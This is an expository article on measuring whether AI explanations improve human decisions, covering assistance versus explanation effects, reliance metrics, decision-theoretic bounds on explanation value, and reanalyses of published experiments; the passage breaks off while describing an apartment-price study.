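# Task performance as a measure of whether AI explanations improve human decisions

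## What is tested when an explanation is judged by the decisions it produces

Explainable AI research tries to give people the reasons for an AI system's output along with the output itself. Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision. For example, software estimates whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a borrower will repay, and a doctor or loan officer decides what to do. For such systems, the most direct test of an explanation is whether people who see it with the AI's output decide better than people who see the output alone. Medical diagnosis suits this test well because a biopsy or a panel of experts can supply a reference standard, which is the answer researchers treat as correct when scoring decisions.

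A dermatologist looks at a magnified photograph of a mole and has to decide whether it is a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless nevus. She first decides alone. An AI system then gives its verdict, "melanoma". Finally, the system explains that verdict with a line of text naming thick branched lines and a grey pattern, and with white outlines around the parts of the image where it detected them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) reports a study with 116 clinicians built around these three stages.

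The AI's verdict is its prediction. The text and the outlines are the explanation, which means anything else on the screen that conveys why the system made that prediction. Diagnosing the mole is the end-task, the decision that the system exists to help its intended users make. A proxy task is an easier or cheaper task whose result researchers use to forecast performance on the end-task, such as having the dermatologist guess what the AI will conclude about the mole.

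Suppose, with invented numbers, that she diagnoses 70% of moles correctly alone, 78% with the prediction and 79% with the prediction and the explanation. The assistance effect is performance with the prediction alone minus performance without AI, here 8 percentage points. The explanation effect is performance with prediction and explanation minus performance with the same prediction alone, here 1 point. A researcher who skipped the middle stage would report that "explainable AI" raised accuracy by 9 points, and 8 of those would have nothing to do with the explanation:

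(prediction and explanation) − (no AI) = assistance effect + explanation effect

Comparing the last stage only with performance without AI can even make a harmful explanation look helpful. If the dermatologist scored 75% in the last stage, her score would still be 5 points higher than without AI, even though the explanation had lowered it by 3 points.

An experiment by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, provides real data for the same subtraction. Separate groups of online workers judged whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. Workers without AI answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for those given a simulated AI's recommendation and 74% for those given both the recommendation and an explanation. The recommendation accounts for 22 points of the 28-point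 gain, and the explanation for 6. The 46% and 68% figures are imprecise because those groups were small, with 18 people without AI and 19 with only the recommendation.

Comparing people's decisions with and without an explanation isolates the explanation's effect only if the AI's prediction stays the same. Explainable models often differ in accuracy from the ordinary models they would replace, so a study that swaps one for the other changes the predictions as well as adding explanations. Chanda and colleagues avoided this by showing clinicians the explainable model's own predictions with the reasons removed. Much of the literature does not separate the two effects. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková et al., 2025), which covers 82 studies, defines "performance" as how well a user does the task with the prediction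 and the explanation together. A high score on that measure does not show how much the explanation contributed.

Explanations take several forms. A heatmap colours the regions of an image that contributed most to the prediction. Similar cases are past examples that the system treats as close to the present one, such as photographs of moles with known diagnoses. A feature list names the inputs that most influenced the prediction, such as a patient's age and a blood value. Written reasoning is prose in which a language model argues from the findings to a conclusion.

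Heatmaps are common in skin-cancer research. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers. A heatmap leaves the user to infer why the highlighted area mattered. If the highlighted corner of a mole contains a suspicious pattern, the dermatologist will assume that the pattern led to the diagnosis, but the heatmap shows only which area influenced it. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap, and they added named features to their outlines to close it.

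### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers usually sort tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do, a scheme from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017).

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors making diagnoses. They also allow a looser version, in which experts do a simpler or partial form of the task to save time and widen the pool of volunteers. Most of the medical evidence is of this looser kind. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under set conditions, outside patient care. A dermatologist judging photographs on a screen, for example, cannot question or examine the patient.

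Judging an explanation by the decisions it produces takes expert time. Chanda and colleagues needed 14 board-certified dermatologists to annotate 3,611 images for training the system, before the clinicians in the experiment had judged anything. But the researcher has to assume relatively little, mainly that the participants and cases resemble those in actual use. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask how much an explanation from another human would have helped, a baseline that the subtraction above does not include.

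Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say how the input would have to change to change the model's output. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Their success rate measures simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output from this information.

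Experiments that use a simple task in place of the real one are cheap. Buçinca and colleagues paid 200 online workers $2 each for a forward-simulation task that took seven minutes on average. But the researcher has to assume that what makes an explanation good on the simple task also makes it good on the real one, and the same team found that results on the two can differ.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a stand-in for quality and shows that a new method scores better on it. This takes computing time and needs no ethics approval, so it is reasonable when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. It also relies on the strongest assumption, that someone has already shown with human subjects that the property matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim reserve the phrase "proxy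 tasks" for this level of evaluation. Later authors, including Buçinca and colleagues, also apply it to forward simulation. The wider sense is more useful here because both methods are used to predict something that nobody has yet measured.

In 2017, it was still unclear how good those forecasts were. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and end-task performance in the cells. For example, one cell might show how well a shallow decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. If enough cells were filled, researchers could work out which kinds of task are similar and predict the remaining results. Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that every cell would require an expensive experiment in a real application.

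Few papers on explainable AI report tests with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could confirm a test with human participants in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because the search left out workshop papers and missed papers that tested people but did not use phrases such as "user evaluation" in their titles or abstracts. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five tested with users. Even that share overstates the evidence on decisions, because many of the human tests Suh and colleagues read only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

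### Scoring the decisions

When people make real decisions, researchers need to count more than right and wrong answers. Suppose a dermatologist judges 100 moles with an AI's help, and 20 are melanomas.

| Mole | AI's verdict | Number of moles | Dermatologist's final verdict right | Dermatologist's final verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Melanoma (right) | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Melanoma | Harmless (wrong) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
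| Harmless | Harmless (right) | 68 | 65 | 3 |
| Harmless | Melanoma (wrong) | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the doctor finds, here 16 of 20 melanomas, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that she clears, here 72 of 80 harmless moles, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 85%. Plain accuracy would be 88%, but when disease is rare it can be high even for a doctor who misses every cancer. A doctor who called all 100 moles harmless would have an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. The 2024 melanoma study and its eye-tracking successor, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), both report balanced accuracy.

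The same table gives two measures of how she used the advice. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, which she did on 8 of the 16 moles it misjudged. Under-reliance is rejecting the AI when it is right, which she did on 4 of the 84 moles it judged correctly.

Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. The AI's balanced accuracy here is 82.5%. If the dermatologist scores 75% unaided, the pair's 85% qualifies. If the AI had scored 88% alone, the assistance effect would still be 10 points, but the dermatologist would have done better by accepting every AI verdict without review.

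Final answers alone don't show whether the AI changed a decision, because a dermatologist who agrees with a wrong verdict may have reached the same conclusion by herself. Some researchers therefore ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, then check whether they change it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance only if the person was right at first, the advice was wrong and the person switched. This is a cleaner measure of the AI's influence, but it requires participants to commit to an answer first, which many would not do in ordinary use. Counting every agreement with wrong advice as over-reliance can give quite a different rate for the same doctors than counting only switches, so a reader comparing studies has to check which definition each one used.

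A single accuracy figure can also hide what an explanation did. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was set to be correct 75% of the time. Participants who saw only an overall recommendation followed it on 67.8% of the trials where it was right. With a display that added explanations and separate advice for each type of input, that figure was 77.4%, but successful overrides of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

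The share of appropriate responses still rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. People were more inclined to agree but no better at telling good advice from bad. At those same rates, the richer display would have lowered the share of appropriate responses if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time.

### Other purposes of an explanation

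All of these measures assume that an explanation is meant to improve a decision, but people also want explanations for other reasons, such as finding faults in the model. Image classifiers sometimes learn to associate melanoma with rulers or surgical ink marks that appear in the training photographs. A heatmap centred on a ruler can reveal this problem to a developer even if it never changes a diagnosis. Doshi-Velez and Kim place this use under safety, since nobody can list in advance every situation in which a complex system might fail. They also list gaining scientific knowledge from the model and detecting discrimination that no one thought to define beforehand.

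Explanations can also let people contest a decision. Someone refused a bank loan needs to know the grounds before she or her lawyer can dispute them, however good the loan officer's judgement was. The law may also demand reasons. Shortly before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, Doshi-Velez and Kim expected it to create a right to explanation for decisions that significantly affect people. In the 2024 study, Chanda and colleagues read the regulation as requiring that end users be able to interpret any decision based on an algorithm.

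An explanation that has no measured effect in a diagnostic experiment may still serve any of these other purposes, each of which would need its own test. Decision support is nonetheless the most common purpose in medicine. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found it in 50 of their 82 studies, compared with 24 that used explanations to assess what a system could do, 9 that used them to learn about the medical domain, 3 to improve the model and 1 to audit it. Only 23 of the 82 measured how well people performed the task.

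## Theory: how much an explanation could improve a decision

An experiment that finds no effect from explanations is hard to interpret, because the explanations may have been poor or people may already have been doing as well as the evidence allowed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025, revised 2026) uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, to estimate how much decisions in a task could improve and how much of that improvement people achieve.

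The theory starts from a decision problem, which has four parts. The states are the ways the world might be, and the actions are what the decision-maker can do. The utility is a score for each combination of action and state. The prior is the probability of each state before the decision-maker learns anything about the specific case.

Their main example is a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its scores weighted by the probability of each state. The expected utility of a biopsy therefore equals the probability of disease.

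| Probability of disease | Expected utility of a biopsy | Expected utility of no biopsy | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | No biopsy |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 | Biopsy |

The score for no biopsy therefore sets the threshold for ordering one. Guo and colleagues picked a score of 0.5 only for demonstration. If the cancer is dangerous and the biopsy is a minor procedure, a physician would want a much lower score. At 0.05, she would order a biopsy whenever the probability of cancer was above 5%.

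The best action depends only on the difference between the two actions' scores in each state, so giving a missed disease the same 0.5 as a healthy patient spared a biopsy does not by itself make the scoring too lenient. Subtracting 2 points from both actions whenever the disease is present would lower the score for a missed disease to −1.5 and leave every best action in the table unchanged.

A signal is any information the physician gets before she acts, such as a scan, a prediction or an explanation. Its value of information is the best expected utility she can achieve with the signal minus the best she can achieve with only the prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of a clinic's patients have the disease. Without a signal, she does best to biopsy nobody, which scores 0.5, because biopsying everybody would average 0.4. A scan divides the patients into two equal groups, with disease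 rates of 70% and 10%. She biopsies the first group, for an average of 0.7, and leaves the second alone, for 0.5. Her overall average is 0.6, so the scan's value of information is 0.1.

If the scan had instead produced groups at 45% and 35%, she would have learned something about every patient but still ordered no biopsies, so the scan would have had no value for this decision.

These calculations assume an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal occurs with each state, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and always picks the best action given those beliefs. Her expected score is therefore an upper bound on the average score of real people with the same signals.

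### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

An AI system usually computes its explanation from the case, such as the photograph of a mole, and its own prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation cannot help an ideal reasoner who already has both. The argument goes as follows:

1. The same case and prediction always produce the same explanation.
2. Once the case and the prediction are known, the explanation is therefore just as likely to appear if the patient is ill as if she is healthy.
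3. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the probability of disease only if it is more likely in one state than in the other. The probability of disease therefore stays where the case and the prediction had put it.
4. If the probabilities stay the same, so do the expected utility of each action, the best action and the score it earns.

Since this holds for every case, it also holds on average:

best expected utility (case, prediction and explanation) = best expected utility (case and prediction)

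Guo and colleagues derive this result from a theorem by David Blackwell, which implies that a signal computed from another signal can never be more useful than the original. Some explanation methods are partly random, so the same photograph can yield slightly different heatmaps. The result still holds if the randomness is unrelated to whether the patient is ill.

The prediction is just as redundant if the ideal reasoner has every input that the model used, because she could compute it herself. The assistance effect and the explanation effect would then both be zero for her.

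An explanation can therefore help only by making up for limits in how people use information. A dermatologist does not know exactly how often each visible pattern goes with melanoma, and she cannot take in every detail of a photograph. Guo and colleagues describe how an explanation might help with different limits. If she overlooks a faint grey pattern, an outline around it makes it easier to notice and use. If she has the right beliefs but chooses carelessly under time pressure, she can compare the highlighted features with those she expected and so judge whether the prediction is likely to be right. A user who knows nothing about the disease or the AI's record could not make that comparison and would need an explanation that stated the relevant fact outright, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

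The wording of a written explanation can also limit what a reader can learn from it. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) extends the ideal-reasoner benchmark to AI information expressed in language, using the choice of a treatment as an example. If a system writes "possible melanoma" both for moles with a 30% probability of melanoma and for moles with a 70% probability, even an ideal reader cannot tell the two groups apart from those words.

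If an explanation's value depends on how people's decisions fall short, a developer cannot judge that value by inspecting only the model. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an attempt to train a language model to write explanations that improve human decisions. In a randomized experiment, people who read these explanations had an estimated accuracy of 63.7%, over 8% better than with alternatives that included explanations from models trained with other kinds of reward. A comparison between training methods does not by itself measure the explanation effect.

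### When the clinician and the model see different things

A dermatologist who meets the patient can learn things that a photograph leaves out, such as whether the mole has changed in recent months and how it feels. These observations raise the best score she could reach. The explanation still would not help her if she were an ideal reasoner, because the system computes it from inputs she already has.

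A real dermatologist's extra knowledge gives an explanation another way to help. If the explanation shows that the model relied only on colour, she knows that its verdict did not reflect the mole's recent growth and can take that into account herself.

Private knowledge also complicates measurement, because researchers rarely have a record of it. If they calculate the upper bound only from the model's inputs, a well-informed doctor could exceed it. Guo and colleagues suggest using her decisions as a stand-in for what she knows. They calculate how well an ideal reasoner could do with the model's inputs alone and with the doctor's decisions added. If the decisions raise the score, she must have known something useful that was not in the model's inputs, and the higher score becomes the upper bound.

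The proof no longer applies if the model uses information that the physician does not have. Suppose a model uses a blood value from a patient's record, and the physician sees only the X-ray and the prediction. An explanation that lists the blood value gives her a new fact about the patient, which could help even an ideal reasoner. A study of such a model could correctly find that explanations improve decisions, but showing physicians the blood value without calling it an explanation might have worked just as well.

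### Three quantities and how to estimate them

The theoretical value of explanation is the best expected utility a decision-maker can achieve with the full case minus the best they can achieve with only the prior. It measures how much anyone could gain by telling the cases apart, and it is the same for every explanation of a given task. If it is tiny, there is little reason to test explanations on that task.

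Researchers can estimate how much an explanation could improve a decision before running an experiment on people, using a set of cases with known answers. They count how often each state occurs with each signal and calculate the best action for each signal. With images or text, every case is unique, so counting would assign each case its own answer and make the ideal reasoner look perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and learn the probability of disease in each group from one part of the data. They accept a grouping only if its score on the rest of the data is almost as high as on the first part.

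Grouping throws away detail, so the resulting score is an upper bound only for people who see the cases in the same grouped form. A doctor looking at the original X-ray could in principle exceed that bound. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend showing participants the simplified cases.

The utility can also be uncertain, for instance because doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients. In that case, Guo and colleagues recalculate the value over the whole range of thresholds for acting and report the lowest result.

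They try the method on chest X-rays from a large hospital dataset. They define the disease, cardiac dysfunction, by two blood tests and use the utilities from the biopsy example. The theoretical value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what an ideal reasoner scores with the prior alone.

They also estimate how much an ideal reasoner could gain from each explanation without seeing the X-ray. LIME and SHAP, two common methods that score how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, gave less information about the disease than similar past cases did. The gain from every explanation was well below 0.12.

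An explanation that scores low on this test can still be useful in combination with other information. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, give an example in which two signals are random bits and the state depends on whether they differ. The two bits together determine the state, although either one alone provides no information about it. Similarly, a heatmap might reveal little about the disease by itself but still help a physician interpret the X-ray beneath it.

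The next quantity is the value of the information in a case beyond what the human already uses. Researchers collect people's decisions without the explanation and give only those decisions to an ideal reasoner, who works out what each decision implies about the state. They then subtract the ideal reasoner's score from the best expected utility with the full case. This value depends on how much information the decisions contain, so it can differ a good deal from what their accuracy would suggest. If a doctor got every diagnosis backwards, for example, the value would be zero because the ideal reasoner could reverse her answers.

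*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* applies this idea to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake. Of seven features that the researchers had labelled by hand, a flickering face had the most unused value for people and the least for the AI, which was already using this clue well. Seeing the AI's prediction only partly helped people use it, so an explanation that pointed to the flicker would have been sensible to test.

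Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a design of this kind in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*. They modified SHAP to highlight the inputs that matter most for information missing from people's decisions. In an experiment, participants who saw both the modified and ordinary versions improved more over deciding without AI, making smaller errors, than those who saw only ordinary SHAP or no explanation. This is direct evidence that measuring what information people fail to use can help in designing an explanation, though the participants were crowd workers.

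In the chest X-ray example, the value beyond what the human already uses is again about 0.12. Since that nearly equals the full theoretical value, the "human" decisions on their own must have had almost no value. Guo and colleagues generated these decisions by applying rules to findings in existing radiology reports, such as an enlarged heart, rather than by asking physicians to decide. The example illustrates the calculation but is not evidence about how physicians use X-rays or explanations.

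Measuring the behavioral value of explanation requires a randomized experiment. This value is the effect of the explanation on average utility, which may simply be the share of correct answers. A statistical model can adjust for differences between participants and for the order of the cases.

The behavioral value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by using the prior alone. Guo and colleagues take that as a sign of a badly designed task, since simply telling participants how common each answer was could have helped them.

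Comparing the behavioral value with the other two quantities shows how much of the possible improvement the explanation produced, but not why people missed the rest. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) divide this shortfall into two parts in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They imagine an ideal reasoner who must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did when they disagreed with it, but who can choose the cases. Any gap between this reasoner's score and the unrestricted ideal comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between this reasoner's score and the participants' score comes from following it in the wrong cases.

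### Two text experiments, analysed again

Guo and colleagues apply their method to two published experiments in which online workers judged short texts. The participants had read the original texts, so the estimated ceilings are approximate.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from a travel site, and other workers had written the fake ones for pay. Each group had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews. The classifier used to help them was 87% accurate.

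Workers without AI answered 51.1% correctly, about the same as guessing. Those who saw the prediction answered 61.9% correctly, and those who also saw a heatmap answered 72.5%. The heatmap shaded the ten words with the most weight in the classifier, without showing which answer each word counted toward. Another group saw the prediction with ten randomly chosen words shaded.

In the reanalysis, the real heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10 over the prediction alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.13. Showing two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, raised it by 0.08. The random heatmap raised it by 0.07, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.10.

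A random heatmap contains no information about why the classifier made its prediction. If it produces a gain of 0.07, most of the 0.10 gain from the real heatmap may have come from the presence of shading. Only the remaining 0.03 could be due to the heatmap's content, and the two confidence intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be chance. If a study had compared just two conditions, the prediction alone and the prediction with the real heatmap, the whole 0.10 gain would have seemed to come from the heatmap's information about the model.

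Random shading probably raised accuracy by making workers follow the AI more often. Lai and Tan found that workers followed the prediction in 78.7% of cases with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one, both more often than with the prediction alone. The difference between the two heatmaps was statistically significant, so the real one had some extra influence. But following the AI more often is enough to raise accuracy when it is right 87% of the time and people without it are guessing.

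Suppose that workers followed the AI in 78.7% of cases without any idea of when it was right. They would be correct whenever they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice:

(0.87 × 0.787) + (0.13 × 0.213) = 0.712

That is 71.2%, close to the 72.5% achieved by workers with the real heatmap, so there is little sign in their accuracy that the heatmap helped them recognise the AI's mistakes. Consistent with this, Lai and Tan also found that workers who were told the machine was about 50% accurate, no better than chance, still scored significantly higher than workers who saw only its prediction.

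A medical study could include the same control by outlining randomly chosen parts of a mole. But the hotel-review workers had little way of telling whether a shaded word was relevant, whereas a dermatologist might notice an outline around bare skin and lose confidence in a correct prediction. That would make the real heatmap look better than it was by comparison.

Guo and colleagues estimate that decisions made without an explanation captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value in the deception task, which left plenty of room for improvement. The real heatmap and the similar reviews carried information that those decisions lacked. The random heatmap carried no such information but still achieved about two thirds of the real heatmap's gain. The estimates therefore explain why a gain was possible but cannot show that the information in an explanation produced it.

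The other experiment, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), gave a very different result. Workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The researchers chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the AI was right on 84%, close to what people achieve alone. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's prediction and confidence. Some groups also saw highlighted phrases that supported the predicted answer, or phrases for both answers. In some versions, a researcher had picked the phrases by hand.

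None of the explanations helped much. In the reanalysis, the effects ranged from 0.00 to 0.01 for books and from −0.02 to 0.00 for beers. The worst effect was for beer reviews with highlights supporting both answers, where even the favourable end of the interval was −0.01. The explanations also added almost no information to what people's decisions already contained, except for single-answer highlights on book reviews. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the failure if applied before the experiment, but they made the calculation afterwards.

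The difference between the two experiments also has a simpler explanation. Workers judging beer reviews with the AI's prediction and confidence were already 89% accurate, compared with the AI's 84%. If highlights made them follow the AI more often whether or not it was right, their accuracy would tend to fall towards 84%. In the deception task, the same change in behaviour raised accuracy from 62% towards 87%. Unlike the beer review workers, the deception workers in these comparisons did not see the AI's confidence. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that missing information caused the failure.

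Researchers could test the method by running the calculation before an experiment. Guo and colleagues recommend collecting decisions from a small group without explanations, then choosing the explanation that adds the most information beyond what those decisions already contain. If explanations chosen this way repeatedly beat a random heatmap in new experiments, the case for the method would be much stronger.

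They also apply it to an audit of an AI model. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments, and the auditor had to tell which model had produced a sample of text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that a person may be able to interpret. Three features supplied nearly all the useful information, but the auditor's accuracy rose by only 0.02 with three features and 0.04 with five. The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, used in place of a human, so the result isn't direct evidence about people.

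### Does the user have to be able to check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a different account of why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. It argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. If an AI says there is a way through a maze but gives no explanation, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can check it in seconds and solve the maze only if the path is wrong. Similarly, a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia can confirm an AI's answer about where Albert Einstein was born.

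Highlights in a film review are less conclusive. An AI might call a review positive and highlight praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights explain the prediction, but the user has to read the whole review to find out that the prediction is wrong. Fok and Weld think that most explanations in medicine have this problem, because they describe how the model reached its answer without showing that the answer is correct.

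Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 tasks from published studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three tasks people did as well when they saw the prediction and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld made these judgments after the results were public. The five successes were also puzzles and questions with answers people can look up or work out, whereas a diagnosis can rarely be checked that way at the time.

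Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without proving anything, because it may be correlated with the truth or help the user interpret the rest of the case. The two sides also use different standards. Fok and Weld ask when an explanation leads to complementary performance, while Guo and colleagues ask when it raises expected utility at all, which it can do even if the AI alone would still have scored higher.

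The mole example shows how far the two accounts differ. An AI classifies a mole as melanoma and outlines an area it labels as a grey pattern. The dermatologist can check whether the grey pattern is there, but only a biopsy can confirm the diagnosis. If verification means establishing that the answer is correct, the outline does not make verification possible, so on Fok and Weld's account it should not help.

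Now suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the moles that the AI calls melanoma are melanomas. In two thirds of these cases, the outline surrounds a real grey pattern, and 80% of those moles are melanomas. In the other third, it surrounds a hair or an ink mark, and only 20% are. With the utilities from the biopsy example, a dermatologist who relies on the prediction alone will biopsy every one of these moles and score 0.60. If she checks the outlines, she will biopsy only the moles with a real pattern and score 0.70:

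(2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.70

The outline is worth 0.10 to her even though it does not help her verify any diagnosis. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from it because she would already know the kind of case from the photograph.

Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation can expose a mistake, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung. On that looser reading, checking the outline is a weak form of verification, so the example doesn't contradict their claim. But a looser reading also means their claim rules out less, because almost any explanation that helps someone judge an answer would count as verification.

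The remaining disagreement is a factual one about how often a wrong prediction comes with a visibly wrong explanation. Fok and Weld think this is rare, because an AI can make a bad decision for a plausible reason. If 62% of the moles with a convincing outline were melanomas, compared with 56% of those with a dubious one, the dermatologist would biopsy both kinds, and the outline would not improve the decision. Researchers can measure these percentages for any diagnostic system of this kind by having a few dermatologists judge the outlines for a set of biopsied moles, before they test whether the explanation changes anyone's diagnosis.

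## Experiments that compare proxy tasks with the decision itself

Having a few dermatologists judge an AI's outlines is a proxy task that costs less than testing whether the outlines improve their diagnoses. It is worth running only if explanations that do well on it also do well on the end-task, the decision itself. Buçinca and colleagues tested a common proxy task, predicting the AI's answer, by comparing it with a task in which people gave their own answers. The two experiments used the same photographs of meals, the same simulated AI and nearly the same explanations.

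### The fat-content experiments

In the proxy task, 183 online workers each saw 24 plates of food and predicted whether the AI would decide that fat made up at least a given percentage of each plate's nutrients. They could see the plate's true fat content. For half of the plates, the explanation was four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI made mistakes on six plates, and its explanations could show why. One explanation listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

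In the end-task, a second sample of 102 workers judged the fat content themselves. Sixty-five of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. The explanations were again similar meals for half of the plates and ingredient lists for the rest.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: workers who preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
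| End-task: workers who preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| End-task: meals judged correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| End-task: meals judged correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Workers' preferences and trust both reversed between the two tasks. In the proxy task, 58% of workers put more trust in the AI that showed similar meals, while in the end-task 65% put more trust in the one that listed ingredients. A designer who used the proxy task to predict which explanation people would like when making decisions would have chosen the wrong one.

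The accuracy results are weaker evidence against the proxy task. Workers predicted the AI's answers equally well with both explanations, and their overall accuracy in the end-task did not differ significantly between the two either. But the proxy task did not reveal the difference in accuracy on meals that the AI got wrong, and in medicine such cases may matter most. Workers in the proxy task preferred the explanation that exposed more of the AI's errors, while workers in the end-task preferred the other one. With only two explanations to compare, the match between the proxy-task preference and the explanation that exposed more errors could be a coincidence.

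Explanations of either kind raised workers' accuracy by an average of 6 points over the recommendation alone. Buçinca and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02, but their test appears to treat all 2,016 answers as independent although each worker gave 24, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The comparison of 63% with 48% is more reliable because the same workers saw both explanations. The team also repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same main effects.

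The workers' average score of 64% in the proxy task is hard to interpret because it depends partly on how competent people assume the AI to be, as well as on what they learn from the explanation. The workers could see the true fat content and the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75%.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to medicine. The participants were lay people with little at stake, and the researchers had decided in advance where the simulated AI would fail. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 19 healthcare papers from their review for simulating the AI, reasoning that real models and explanation methods have limitations that a design must account for. They excluded another 18 because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, as when people without medical training evaluate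 a system for predicting breast cancer.

Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because the two tasks demand different amounts of attention. People tend to avoid mental effort, but having to predict the AI's answer pushes them to study the explanation. In the proxy task, 61% of workers said the ingredient lists took more thought, so they may have preferred similar meals because these were easier. Someone judging a meal, however, can glance at the list, take it as a sign that the AI is competent and accept the recommendation. The question had only two possible answers, so workers' 48% accuracy with the lists on meals the AI got wrong means they accepted its answer on the other 52%, compared with 37% when they saw similar meals. This account fits the results, but neither experiment measured how much attention people paid.

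A smaller study offers some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the end-task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred similar meals and ten found them easier to understand, which resembles the proxy-task results more than the end-task results. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people think harder about them. If so, an interview in which a physician talks through a heatmap could overstate how much she would use it on a busy day. But if each person had chosen at random, at least eight of the 11 would have preferred similar meals about one time in nine, and the students may have differed from the online workers in other ways. A proper test would randomly assign similar people to talk or stay silent.

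### Predicting the AI's output

Simulatability, the ability to predict an AI's output, does not directly help a dermatologist who can already see that output. Her understanding of the system helps only if she can use it to recognize when the output is likely to be wrong, and acts on that. For example, she might learn that the system calls every mole with a grey pattern a melanoma. She could then predict its output very well, but she would make better diagnoses only if she also knew which grey patterns are harmless.

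Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, checked the link between a proxy task and the decision itself by having the same people do both. Across four experiments, 3,800 lay participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Every group received the same predictions, so only the presentation could explain a difference between groups. In the main design, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

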